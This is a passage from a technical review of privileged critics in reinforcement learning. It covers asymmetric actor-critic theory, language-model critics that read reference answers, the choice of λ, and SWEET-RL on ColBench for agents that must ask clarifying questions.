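| ε_td | Only K critic updates; shrinks as K^(−1/4) | Remains | Remains |
| ε_app | The critic's features cannot represent the values exactly | Remains | Remains, with different features |
| ε_shift | The situations m steps later, where the critic bootstraps, differ from those it trains on | Remains | Remains |
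| ε_alias | Bootstrapping through agent states that merge different beliefs | Remains | Zero |
| ε_nac | Only T policy updates; shrinks as T^(−1/2) | Remains | Remains |
| ε_actor | Only N steps to estimate each policy update; shrinks as N^(−1/4) | Remains | Remains |
| ε_inf | The agent state implies a different belief from the full history | Remains | Zero |
| ε_grad | The policy's features cannot fit the advantages exactly | Remains | Remains, and may be larger |

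Both terms that vanish measure the distance between the belief given the full history and the belief given only the agent state. More critic or policy updates would not reduce them. If the agent state keeps everything relevant from the history, they are also zero for the symmetric critic, and the asymmetric critic loses this advantage.

The last row shows the drawback of using the extra information. The algorithm computes a policy update by fitting the advantages with functions of the agent state and the action. The asymmetric critic's advantages also depend on the hidden state, which is not an input to these functions, so some error can remain even if the trainer stores a separate value for every case. The asymmetric bound is therefore lower only when removing the aliasing terms reduces it by more than any increase in ε_grad and the other terms that differ.

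The analysis compares upper bounds rather than measured performance, and the bounds can be very loose. In the tiger example with γ = 0.9 and one-step bootstrapping, ε_alias is about 20, although no value in the problem exceeds 10. The critic's actual error, averaged in the same way, is about 1. Such a bound can show a source of error, but not how much time a privileged critic will save.

The proof also assumes a linear critic, which predicts values as a weighted sum of fixed features, and a fixed rule for updating the agent state. Recurrent networks don't meet the second assumption, because they learn what to remember as they train. Lambrechts and colleagues argue that the result still matters for them, because a network's memory can merge different situations throughout training, particularly at the start. They suggest treating the choice of what to remember as an extra action, which would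 extend the theory to learned memory, but acknowledge that engineers don't usually train recurrent networks this way.

A result from control engineering fits the theory. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) describes policies that must adapt to thruster failures without receiving fault data. In one test, a policy without memory scored 4.8% when trained with an ordinary critic and 66.4% when the critic received the true fault data. Adding memory raised the latter score only to 70.2%, and no policy with memory scored above 4.0% without a privileged critic. Aliasing is likely to be severe for a policy without memory, but the experiment didn't measure it and so doesn't establish that it caused the gap.

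### Averaging the critic over the belief

The constant C in the bound is small only if the policies in training already visit the situations that matter, and the theory doesn't address the difficult problem of how they would find those situations. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes exploration in its analysis and reaches a less favourable conclusion about the ordinary method.

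Even in problems where different beliefs lead to noticeably different observations, an ordinary asymmetric actor-critic that stores a separate entry for every history can need a number of episodes that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof relies on standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. Under those assumptions, finding a good policy takes a super-polynomial amount of computation. The method does a roughly fixed amount of computation per episode, so it also needs a super-polynomial number of episodes.

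Their remedy is to do more computation with each episode. The ordinary method updates the policy only for histories that occurred, using the critic's value for the one state that accompanied each. Cai and colleagues instead average the critic over the belief and update the policy for all histories at once:

π_new(a | h) ∝ π_old(a | h) · exp( η Σₛ b(s) Q(h, s, a) )

Here η is a step size. An action becomes more likely if its value is high on average over the states that might be the true one. Averaging also removes the noise from using a single state, which Baisero and Amato had described as a random stand-in for the belief.

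There are far too many full histories to update, so the practical version keeps only a window of recent observations and actions, which is all the finished policy needs. To estimate the belief from each window, the trainer explores with policies that can see the state and builds a model of how states change and what observations they produce, leaving out states that are too rare to learn about.

With this method, the number of episodes grows only polynomially, while computing time grows faster than polynomially but more slowly than exponentially. In earlier methods without privileged information, both grew faster than polynomially, so privileged information saves data here.

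The belief-weighted method earned more reward than the ordinary asymmetric actor-critic in seven of eight tiny settings, by up to 13%. These settings had two or three states and episodes of five or ten steps, and the history was enough to work out the state. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that scaling the method to the large problems for which engineers use neural networks would take considerable work.

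The two theories are compatible. Lambrechts and colleagues show which errors the state removes from an existing algorithm if its memory is fixed and its exploration is adequate. Cai and colleagues show that the same kind of algorithm can still need too much data in the worst case, and they replace it with a different one.

### Choosing what to show the critic

Both analyses assume that the trainer has the full state. Ebi and colleagues' proof that the gradient is unbiased does not require this, so the privileged signal could even be the action that an expert with access to the state would choose. Cai and colleagues prove that a policy trained to copy such an expert can fall short of the best achievable policy, even with unlimited data. Giving the expert's action to the critic instead avoids this problem, because the policy still learns from its own rewards.

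So many signals are allowed that the trainer needs a way to choose among them. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests.

The trainer can run the *residual test* before training, on episodes from a policy that acts at random. One model predicts the future reward from the history and action, and another predicts the privileged signal from the same inputs. The trainer subtracts these predictions from the actual values to get residuals, then checks whether the reward residuals are related to the signal residuals. If they are, the signal carries information about the reward that the history does not. The trainer shuffles the reward residuals between episodes many times to see how strong a relation could arise by chance.

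The *prediction test* measures how much the signal reduces squared error on new episodes by comparing a critic trained with the signal to one trained without it. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Ebi and colleagues treated each time step as a separate observation. The 2026 revision treats each whole episode as one observation, which is sounder because steps in the same episode are related, so counting them separately can exaggerate the evidence.

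They tried both tests on a randomly generated problem with 20 states, each described by five numeric features. The policy could see features 1 and 2, but the reward depended almost entirely on features 4 and 5. The p-values in the table are averages over ten runs, and a low value means chance is an unlikely explanation for the signal's apparent usefulness. The last column adds up the policy's average returns at regular checks during training, so both faster learning and a better final policy raise it.

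| Features given to the critic besides the history | Residual test, p | Prediction test, p | Sum of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106,000 |
| 1, 2 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 107,000 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 108,000 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 107,000 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 111,000 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 123,000 |
| All five | 0.038 | 0.07 | 119,000 |

Both tests identified the most useful signal, which improved the sum of returns by 16% over the ordinary critic. Its lead over the full state is much smaller than the spread between runs, which is about 18,000, so the experiment doesn't show that leaving out feature 3 helped. The signal with features 1 to 4 did very well on the prediction test but hardly improved the policy, which shows that better forecasts of reward don't always lead to better choices of action.

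Ebi and colleagues also trained policies on twelve standard tasks, with 20 runs for each method. In Car-Flag, a critic that received only the car's velocity as its privileged signal led to faster learning and better final policies than one that received the full state. Smaller signals can save computing time too. In the two Memory-Four-Rooms tasks, training with a critic that received both the history and the full state took 58% and 66% longer than with an ordinary critic, while training with a partial view of the rooms took 6% and 12% longer.

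The largest gain came in a task where the policy has to balance a pole on a cart but can see only positions, not speeds. The policy's final score was 0.06 with an ordinary critic, 0.57 when the critic had the full state, and 0.58 when the critic had just the speed at which the pole was turning. It was 0.17 when the critic had just the speed of the cart.

Privileged signals did not always help. In Repeat First, the policy sees a playing card at the start and has to keep naming its suit as other cards appear. Training with the ordinary critic gave a final score of 0.83, while training with a critic given the first card's suit gave 0.35. The results varied widely between runs, so some of this gap may be chance. Another possible cause is that the policy and the critic shared a recurrent memory. A critic that receives the suit directly can work without storing it in memory, so training the critic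 may no longer help the policy to remember it. In Count Recall, where the policy must say how often a card has appeared, the ordinary critic beat four of the five privileged signals.

An unbiased gradient doesn't rule out such failures, because the theorem assumes exact values for the current policy and doesn't cover what a shared network learns to retain while the critic is still inaccurate.

### What theory was still missing in mid-2026

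*Reinformed Dreamer* (July 2026) reviews the theory and identifies several gaps. Both analyses of learning after a finite amount of training, by Lambrechts and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, assume access to the full state, so they don't cover the partial signals that Ebi and colleagues recommend. Most of the experiments used critics with recurrent networks, and researchers had several hypotheses but no settled explanation for why privileged information helps these critics. There was also no detailed theory of why it helps when training a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to actions, or when training a network to summarise its history.

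## Language-model critics that read the reference answer

A language model works from the whole prompt and everything it has written so far, so it rarely has the merged memories that made the hidden state useful to critics in the tiger example. In mathematics and programming, the prompt usually determines the reference answer as well, so an ideal critic would gain nothing from reading it. Actual critics, however, predict much better when they can read the answer. The benefit to the policy is smaller and less consistent.

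### Why group averages replaced critics

Developers who first trained language models on human feedback used PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy and uses a critic to compute advantages. The critic was usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single number instead of text, so it took up about as much memory as the policy and needed its own training. Accurate values were also hard to learn, because the value of a half-finished solution depends on both the mathematics and the mistakes that this particular policy is likely to make. A group average removes the need for a critic by using the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt as the baseline.

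Badly chosen settings may have given critics a worse reputation than they deserve. The parameter λ controls how much PPO relies on actual rewards. For a token k steps before the end of a response, the final reward has weight λᵏ. At λ = 0.95, a common value in early work with human feedback, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the training signal for the early tokens of a long response comes only from the critic's estimates. Venkatraman and colleagues note that several studies compared λ = 1 only with values low enough to make the reward negligible for early tokens, and that DeepSeek's report on R1 compared only 0.95 and 1.

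Group averages also have drawbacks. Every token in a response gets the same credit, training has to wait for the slowest response in each group, and each extra attempt at one prompt uses computing time that could have gone to another prompt. These problems get worse as responses grow to tens of thousands of tokens. In July 2026, Zhang, Wu and colleagues brought back the critic in *ReDiPPO* and gave it the reference answer as input. Venkatraman and colleagues and Qi and colleagues did the same in August.

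### What the critic may read

Venkatraman and colleagues call their critic a *privileged value function*. It produces a prediction before each token, and the trainer credits the token with

A = R − V(h, z)

where R is the reward for the finished response, h is the prompt and the text before the token, and z is the privileged information. This is the case λ = 1, so the critic's prediction is only a baseline. To train the critic, they take every partial response, label it with the reward that the finished response earned, and fit the critic's output as a probability of success.

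Under the independence condition, z can include a reference answer, a sample proof, a grading rubric or the hidden state of an environment. It can also include the other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, because the policy wrote those responses separately. It cannot include anything that results from the token being scored. For example, when a programming agent edits a file, the critic may read the hidden tests while scoring the edit, but not the error messages that the edit will produce. Once the agent receives those messages, they are part of the history, and the critic can use them to score later tokens.

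The reward can also leak through the critic's weights if the trainer updates the critic on a response and then uses it to score that same response. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore score each response before training the critic on it. In *VASPO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead update the critic on each new batch first, so that it keeps up with the policy, and then use it to compute that batch's advantages. The leak may do little harm. If the update moved every prediction a tenth of the way towards the actual reward, every advantage would shrink by a tenth, much as happens with a group average. But if the critic memorised some responses faster than others, their advantages would shrink by different amounts, which could bias the gradient.

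### Better predictions and noisier gradients

The inequality that Ebi and colleagues used also implies that the best prediction from h and z is on average at least as good as the best prediction from h alone, because a critic given both can always leave z unused.

In the calendar example, suppose the policy answers "4 March" nine times in ten. It is then right 66% of the time. A critic that sees only the prompt minimizes its average squared error by predicting 0.66, which gives an error of 0.22. A critic that also sees the intended date can predict 0.9 when the user means March and 0.1 when the user means April, which lowers the error to 0.09.

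Venkatraman and colleagues expect better predictions to make the gradient less noisy. That is usually reasonable, but the inequality does not guarantee it. In the calendar example, the better-informed critic raises the variance of the gradient from 3.5 to 8.0 and leaves its average at 0.4. The rare answer "3 April" has a direction term of −10, compared with +1.1 for "4 March", so the advantages on the rare answer account for most of the noise. Those advantages are +0.9 or −0.9 with the better-informed critic and +0.34 or −0.66 with the ordinary one.

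In the calendar example, the critic receives information that can't be worked out from the prompt. When the prompt determines the answer, extra information can help only by making the critic's estimates easier to compute. The same is true when z consists of other responses to such a prompt, because an ideal critic would correctly predict how often the policy succeeds from each point without them. Venkatraman and colleagues warn that too much extra text can make the critic's task harder.

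### Puzzles, programs and Sudoku

Venkatraman and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task, all with the 4-billion-parameter policy Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Reasoning Gym is a collection of automatically generated puzzles. In CodeIO, the model predicts a program's output from its input, or finds an input that would produce a given output. In Sudoku, it fills in one cell per turn. The ordinary and privileged critics had the same training and computing resources and differed only in their inputs.

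| Task | Privileged input | Responses per prompt | Runs per method | Policy updates | Final training reward, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Correct answer | 1 | 2 | 800 | Privileged critic, ordinary critic |
| Reasoning Gym | Correct answer | 8 | 2 | 800 | Privileged critic, ordinary critic, group average |
| CodeIO | The other three responses and their rewards | 4 | 3 | 650 | Privileged critic, group average, ordinary critic |
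| Sudoku | Solved grid | 4 | 3 | 600 | Privileged critic, group average, ordinary critic |

They measured the quality of each critic by its *explained variance*:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

A perfect critic has an explained variance of 1, and a critic that always predicts the same number has an explained variance of 0. If half of all responses succeed, Var(R) is 0.25, and a critic with an explained variance of 0.6 leaves a variance of 0.1 in the advantages. Constant errors do not affect explained variance, so adding 0.2 to every prediction would not change it.

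The privileged critic had a higher explained variance than the ordinary one in all four settings. The gains in explained variance and in reward were both smallest in Reasoning Gym with eight responses per prompt and largest in Sudoku.

Sudoku probably gained most because a half-filled grid is so hard to judge. A wrong digit often breaks no rule when the policy writes it and causes a contradiction only many turns later. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to notice the mistake, while a critic with the solved grid only has to compare digits. Sudoku also takes many turns, so later events are more likely to obscure the effect of each move.

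The CodeIO result may be more widely useful because it needs no reference answer. The critic read only the policy's other attempts and their rewards, which group training produces anyway. A leave-one-out group average is itself a simple privileged critic that returns the mean of the other attempts' rewards. Venkatraman and colleagues also tried a method they call TETHER, which mixes this average with an ordinary critic's predictions, using the weights that would have best predicted earlier rewards. Training starts with the group average alone and relies more on the critic as its predictions improve. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but fell short of the plain group average in Sudoku.

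### Where in a response the answer helps

Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with two kinds of critic, one of which could read the reference answer and a worked solution. The two were almost equally accurate near the start of a response. At the last token, the critic that could read the answer and solution explained 97% of the variance in reward, and the other explained 53%. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they split responses into ten equal parts. In the last part, explained variance was 55% with the answer and 19% without it for one model, and 80% with it and 21% without it for another.

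At the end of a response, a critic with the reference answer can compare it with the model's answer, whereas an ordinary critic has to check the reasoning. At the start there is little to compare, so both critics can do little more than estimate how often the policy solves such problems, which a group average already does quite well. The hidden answer therefore reduces noise mainly in the last tokens, and the policy may have made its important choices long before then. As a result, a large rise in explained variance can improve the policy only slightly.

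In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the critic other responses to the same prompt, ideally one correct and one incorrect. They added the reference answer only if all the other responses were incorrect. The table compares the studies that measured accuracy on problems outside the training set, although they used different benchmarks.

| Study | Policy | Privileged input | Gain over an ordinary critic, in percentage points |
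|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Answer and solution | Within 0.3 of zero |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Answer | 0.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | OLMo3-7B | Answer | 1.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Answer | 1.1 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Other responses, sometimes the answer | 3.7 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Other responses, sometimes the answer | 6.8 |

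Liang and colleagues' gains may have been larger because their critic could read other attempts. A reference answer shows what is correct, but other attempts also show the mistakes the current policy tends to make, which helps the critic predict how well the policy will do. Their ordinary critic also left more room for improvement, since on the 4-billion-parameter model it reached only 43.5%, against 45.2% for a group average. No study has compared the two kinds of privileged input with everything else held equal.

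### Making a critic stable

Qi and colleagues investigated why training with a critic so often fails. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, for 1,500 rounds with 1,024 responses per round. A sound method should bring the training reward close to 1 on such a small set, so a failure would suggest a fault in the method. They then changed one component at a time.

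The training reward rose and then collapsed under PPO's usual limit on policy changes. PPO limits the relative change in a token's probability, which restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. Qi and colleagues instead limited the absolute change, which made training stable at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.99. They kept λ = 0.99 as a stress test for the next steps because more of the critic's error enters the gradient at that value.

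Next they bounded the critic's values. A standard critic can output any number, although a reward that is always 0 or 1 cannot average 1.4 or −0.3. For such rewards, they convert the raw output x into

V = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π

which always lies between 0 and 1. This removed the extreme predictions, and the training reward could approach 1.

Qi and colleagues also changed what the critic learns to predict. Many implementations train it towards a mixture of the actual reward and its own earlier predictions. At λ = 0.99, the mixture for an early token in a long response contains almost none of the actual reward. Explained variance measured against this mixture quickly approached 1 while the policy's training was still unstable, because the critic was largely predicting its own earlier output. They replaced the mixture with a *Monte Carlo target*, the reward that the finished response earned. Each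 target is noisy but correct on average, and explained variance against it measures how well the critic predicts actual outcomes.

Finally, they stopped dividing the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, a step found in many implementations. Once the policy solves almost every problem, the remaining advantages are small and mostly noise, and the division enlarges them. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, makes them 20 times larger. Training without this step reached a similar reward and did better on held-out problems.

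On a larger set of 40,300 problems, the resulting method, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), beat a group average and a critic that lacked bounded values and unscaled advantages. BPCO used one response per prompt and the group average used 16, with the same total number of responses. Qi and colleagues then tried several kinds of privileged input.

| Privileged input | Training data | Result compared with BPCO without it |
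|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 1,460 mathematics problems | Training reward rises faster, held-out accuracy peaks earlier |
| Reference answer | 40,300 mathematics problems | Faster training and better held-out accuracy |
| Official solution, available for 7,300 problems | The same 40,300 problems | Modest improvement |
| Grading rubric | Open-ended prompts scored by a judge | Better predictions of reward but no better policy |

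In the rubric experiment, the judge graded each response against a rubric written for that prompt, and the critic read the same rubric. The critic's explained variance rose, but again the policy did not improve. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy for the better predictions to matter.

### How much to bootstrap

Setting λ below 1 lets a trained critic's errors bias the gradient, even if the critic reads the reference answer, but it also removes some of the noise in the actual rewards. This noise is considerable in long responses. For example, a good early step gets no reward if the policy makes a mistake 5,000 tokens later.

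A small amount of bootstrapping helped in several experiments. In Reasoning Gym, Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888, at which the first token of an 8,192-token response still gets 40% of its signal from the actual reward. The lower value significantly improved training with both ordinary and privileged critics. At λ = 0.99, that token would get almost none of its signal from the reward, so a coarse search over λ can easily miss the useful range.

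Qi and colleagues adjust λ to the length L of each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The weight of the actual reward at the first token is then about e^(−1/α), regardless of the response's length. With α = 0.4, this is about 8%. Their small test used an ordinary critic for this comparison. A fixed λ of 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but held-out accuracy fell after an early peak. With λ = 1, training was slower and held-out accuracy did not fall. The length-adjusted version gave the best compromise between training speed and held-out accuracy.

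Wei and colleagues used the same formula to measure how the best choice depends on the amount of data per update. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs. All the critics could read the reference answer and a solution. Each percentage in the headings is the weight of the actual reward at the first token of a long response.

| Responses per update | Group average | Critic, 0.005% | Critic, 14% | Critic, 51% |
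|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

With four responses per update, noise is the main problem, and all three critics beat the group average. With a thousand or more, little noise is left but the bias remains, and the critic that bootstraps most heavily does worse than the group average, while the other two match it.

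Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, used λ = 0 for some of their training. Their policy writes proofs of up to 50,000 tokens. The trainer takes part of an earlier attempt, has the policy continue it 16 times for 10,000 tokens each, and scores each continuation by the critic's prediction at its end. The policy learns from these scores without finishing the proofs. If the policy has already solved a problem, the critic can also read one of its earlier successful proofs, and this lowered the critic's average error at all four points in training where they measured it.

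To limit the bias, Wen and colleagues use this shortcut only on problems where the critic's latest measured error was small. On other problems, the policy finishes its proofs and a judge scores them. The method scored 20.6% on a benchmark of olympiad proofs, compared with 18.5% for group-relative training, and matched that 18.5% with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. A variant used the shortcut on every problem once the critic's overall error was low, and its score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% over ten updates. A comparable run that still checked the critic's error on each problem had reached 15.3% by then.

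### Faster training and earlier overfitting

In Qi and colleagues' test on 1,460 problems, the critic that read the reference answer made the training reward rise faster and more steadily. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems were not in the training set, also rose faster at first but peaked earlier and then declined.

An unbiased gradient points towards higher expected reward on the training problems, and the policy can raise that reward by memorising them, so a biased gradient cannot be the basic explanation. The policy wrote about 1,050 responses to each of the 1,460 problems over the whole test. With so much repetition, it can learn habits or even answers that work only on those problems. A less noisy gradient helps it learn these along with more general skills.

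The hidden answer was probably not the specific cause of the overfitting, because lowering λ to 0.99 without privileged input had a similar effect, with faster gains in training followed by a decline on the AIME. Both changes may have brought the policy sooner to the point where it had little left to learn from these problems except their peculiarities. If so, stopping earlier would keep most of the benefit. Comparing held-out accuracy at equal training reward would test this explanation. On the set of 40,300 problems, letting the critic read the answer improved both training reward and AIME accuracy.

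The main results of Venkatraman and colleagues are all training rewards, which cannot rule out overfitting. But overfitting is less likely there, because their Sudoku training used 5,000 puzzles and about eight responses to each, less than a hundredth of the repetition in Qi and colleagues' test.

### Scale and cost

Venkatraman and colleagues experimented only with models of 4 billion parameters and responses of at most about 32,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues tested BPCO on two models with 30 billion parameters each, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token. BPCO did better than a group average on one model and about equally well on the other. All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most of the tasks had answers that a program could check.

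Wei and colleagues provide the best evidence on longer tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to do tasks in a computer terminal, using up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. They tested two critics, both of which read the grading tests and the desired final state. With 512 responses per update, policies trained with the critics scored 37.5% and 38.8%, compared with 32.9% for the group average. With 2,048 responses, all three scored about 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The experiment also had no critic without the privileged input, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from that input.

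A critic also takes extra computing time. Venkatraman and colleagues added two eight-GPU machines to every run that used a critic, which doubled the hardware for Reasoning Gym from two machines to four. In the terminal tasks, a critic with 128 responses per update matched a group average with 512 while using about a quarter of the GPU time. With 2,048 responses per update, the group average matched both critics while using 18–29% less GPU time.

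## Agents that must ask questions while the grader knows the answer

An assistant can't work out from "03/04" alone whether the user meant March 4 or April 3, but it could ask. Training it to ask well is difficult because a question helps only if the agent later makes good use of the reply, and a single reward at the end of a conversation gives useful and useless turns the same credit. A grader that knows the answer can score each turn separately, but it can badly undervalue a useful question because the reply adds nothing to the information the grader already has.

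### Ask or filler

Suppose there are four equally likely answers and the agent has two turns. In the first turn it can ask the user, which always reveals the answer but carries a penalty of 0.1, or write filler, which reveals nothing and carries no penalty. In the second turn it gives an answer and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. An agent that asks gets a total reward of 0.9, while one that writes filler has to guess and gets 0.25 on average.

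Suppose the grader values the first turn by the reward that an agent that also knew the answer would go on to earn. That agent would answer correctly whatever it did in that turn.

| First turn | What an informed agent would earn | What this agent will earn |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Filler | 1 | 0.25 |

Training on the informed agent's values teaches the policy to write filler. More data would not help, because the values are the same for all four answers and there is no noise to average out. Giving the grader the full history, which fixed the state critic in the look-or-skip example, would not help either.

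The grader can safely use the answer to predict the reward the agent will earn. If the agent always guesses the first answer after filler, then filler is worth 1 when the first answer is right and 0 when any of the other three is, which averages to 0.25. Baisero and Amato's history-state values are predictions of this kind. A privileged score for a turn must estimate the agent's own future reward rather than the reward an agent that knew the answer would earn.

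A score based on how the policy continues after a question includes the policy's later mistakes. If the agent ignores the user's reply and guesses anyway, asking is worth only 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, less than filler. That score is correct for the current policy, but it discourages asking until the policy has learned to use replies.

Planning researchers have known about this error for decades. QMDP, a shortcut from 1995, values each action as if the hidden state will become visible on the next step. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) explains that QMDP therefore ignores the value of gathering information. In *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018), Arora, Choudhury and Scherer illustrate the problem with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the other door earns 100. Listening reveals where the tiger is but subtracts 1 from the reward. Opening a door at random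 is worth 50 and listening first is worth 99, but an agent that can see the tiger never listens. They conclude that planners based on such an agent will not listen either.

That is true of a planner that copies the informed agent's actions, but QMDP would listen here. It values opening a door now at 50 and listening first at 99, because it assumes it will know where the tiger is by the next step. It would also assign 99 to any other way of passing the time with a penalty of 1, and 100 to waiting with no penalty. The error changes the agent's behaviour only if some other action uses up a turn with a smaller penalty than listening, such as the filler in the example above.

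A similar problem can arise in mathematical reasoning even when nothing is hidden from the policy. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) score each step of a solution by how much it changes another model's chance of finishing correctly. A very capable model succeeds both before and after a useless step, such as restating the question, so its scores cannot separate good steps from bad ones. Scores based on the policy's own chance of success are correct, but they give the same gradient as the final reward alone. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a model of moderate ability and add its scores to the final reward.

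Keeping the final reward in the training signal does a lot to prevent the policy from learning not to ask. In the ask-or-filler example, the informed agent's advantage is −0.1 for asking and 0 for filler. If the trainer multiplies these by a weight α and adds them to the policy's true values, asking scores 0.9 − 0.1α and filler scores 0.25. Asking scores higher as long as α is below 6.5.

### Good questions and bad luck

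A good question can look useless in a single episode even when the score is correct. Suppose the question only narrows four answers down to two. The agent picks the right one half the time and scores 0.4 on average, compared with 0.25 for filler. But half of the episodes with the question end at −0.1, which is worse than any episode with filler.

This matters if the trainer records only which of two episodes earned more. An episode with filler beats one with the question 62.5% of the time. It wins whenever its guess is right, which happens a quarter of the time. It also wins in half of the remaining cases, because the agent that asked guessed wrong too and lost reward for asking. A policy trained on these wins therefore learns to write filler, although it would learn to ask if trained on average reward.

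Another kind of luck also affects a grader that knows the answer. A programmer might sensibly ask "Can the list be empty?" even if the customer's lists turn out never to be. A grader that has read the finished program may give the question no credit in that case and a lot of credit in another. These scores are right on average over many tasks, but all attempts at the same task share the same luck, as with the calendar prompt.

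### ColBench and SWEET-RL

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, a benchmark for agents that have to ask questions, and a method for training them. In the programming tasks, the agent receives the name of a Python function, its inputs and a rough description, but not details such as how to treat special cases. It has up to ten rounds to question a simulated user. This user is a language model that can read the reference code and answers briefly in plain language. The agent's program must then pass ten hidden tests to earn a reward of 1. In the design tasks, the agent submits drafts of a web page, and a simulated user that can see the desired page describes the differences. The reward is the similarity between the final page and the desired one.

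With no training, Llama-3.1-8B solved 22.4% of the programming tasks when it could ask questions, compared with 6.9% when it had to answer immediately.

SWEET-RL trains a critic that reads the conversation and the reference solution, while the policy sees only the conversation. The critic is itself a language model, and its score for a turn a of L tokens is

A(h, a, z) = (1/L) Σ log [ π_critic(token | h, z) / π_ref(token | h, z) ]

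Here z is the reference solution, h is the conversation so far and the earlier tokens of the turn, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the critic from before its training. A turn scores highly if the trained critic assigns it a higher probability than π_ref does.

To train the critic, Zhou and colleagues take two recorded conversations about the same task and minimize

−log σ( β Σ A(better) − β Σ A(worse) )

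where each sum runs over the agent's turns in one conversation, σ converts a number into a probability and β is a constant. This raises the total score of the conversation that earned more and lowers the other total. No one has to label individual turns, and the critic has to work out which of them made the difference.

The trained critic then scores 16 candidate turns that the policy wrote for the same point in a conversation. The trainer picks one at random from the top half and one at random from the bottom half, then uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the policy more likely to write the higher-scoring one. This stage needs no new conversations with users.

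| Method, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Programming tasks solved | Designs that beat GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| DPO on whole conversations, no critic | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2% | – |
| SWEET-RL, critic with a numerical output | 36.2% | – |
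| SWEET-RL, scores not divided by length | 3.6% | – |

SWEET-RL beat the best alternative by 6.0 and 5.4 percentage points, and matched GPT-4o's 40.4% on the programming tasks. A critic without the reference solution did worse than no critic. When the score wasn't divided by length, the policy's responses kept getting shorter until training collapsed. Zhou and colleagues also tried a critic that was given the solution and predicted the probability of success directly. It generalised poorly, and in one case gave a confusingly worded question in the second of ten rounds a 97% chance of leading to success.

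With 3,000 recorded conversations, the method did worse than DPO without a critic, and it overtook DPO only with more data. On a 70-billion-parameter model, it led by 3.8 points.

### Which future SWEET-RL's critic values

Like Baisero and Amato before them, Zhou and colleagues prove that the policy gradient is correct on average if the critic's scores are exact advantages for the current policy. This is the same condition as in the ask-or-filler example. Zhou and colleagues' training method does not ensure that the critic meets it.

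The critic learns only from totals over whole conversations, and different sets of scores can produce the same totals. Suppose the agent in the ask-or-filler example asks half the time and so earns 0.575 on average. The table gives the advantages of the first turn and the answer for this agent, then for an informed one.

| Conversation | Reward | This agent's advantages | Informed agent's advantages |
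|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then answer correctly | 0.9 | +0.325 and 0 | −0.1 and 0 |
| Filler, then a lucky guess | 1 | −0.325 and +0.75 | 0 and 0 |
| Filler, then a wrong guess | 0 | −0.325 and −0.25 | 0 and −1 |

In every row, the two totals differ by 0.425. The loss depends only on the difference between two conversations' totals, so the 0.425 cancels and both sets of scores fit the data equally well, even though one attributes the failure to the filler and the other to the wrong guess. Zhou and colleagues' proof shows that the loss is the same for the advantages of any policy, as long as the user's replies are predictable.

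There is some reason to expect SWEET-RL's ratios to reflect the wrong set of values. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, describes a 2024 result that ratios of this kind, after preference training, correspond to the values of an optimal policy with the same input. Here the input includes the reference solution, so the values would be those of a policy that, unlike the agent, can see the solution. The result does not apply exactly, because SWEET-RL averages over tokens and real training is imperfect.

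In practice, the critic does seem to rate useful questions highly. In one example it scored a question about whether a list could contain duplicates higher than the alternative, and in the example dialogues the trained agent kept asking questions for longer before answering. ColBench also makes the error less harmful. A question carries no penalty beyond using up one of the ten rounds, so an informed agent's values would usually rank asking and filler equally instead of favouring filler. And since the programming reward is 0 or 1, the approach that succeeds more often also wins more comparisons between conversations.

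The final DPO stage is more affected by chance, because it ranks the candidate turns against a single solution. Suppose a question gains 0.5 in one task out of five and loses 0.05 in the others. It is worth 0.06 on average, but it would rank below a neutral remark in four of the five tasks, so training would usually discourage it. The proof that the gradient is unbiased doesn't cover this case, because it depends on the trainer using the size of each advantage and not just its rank.

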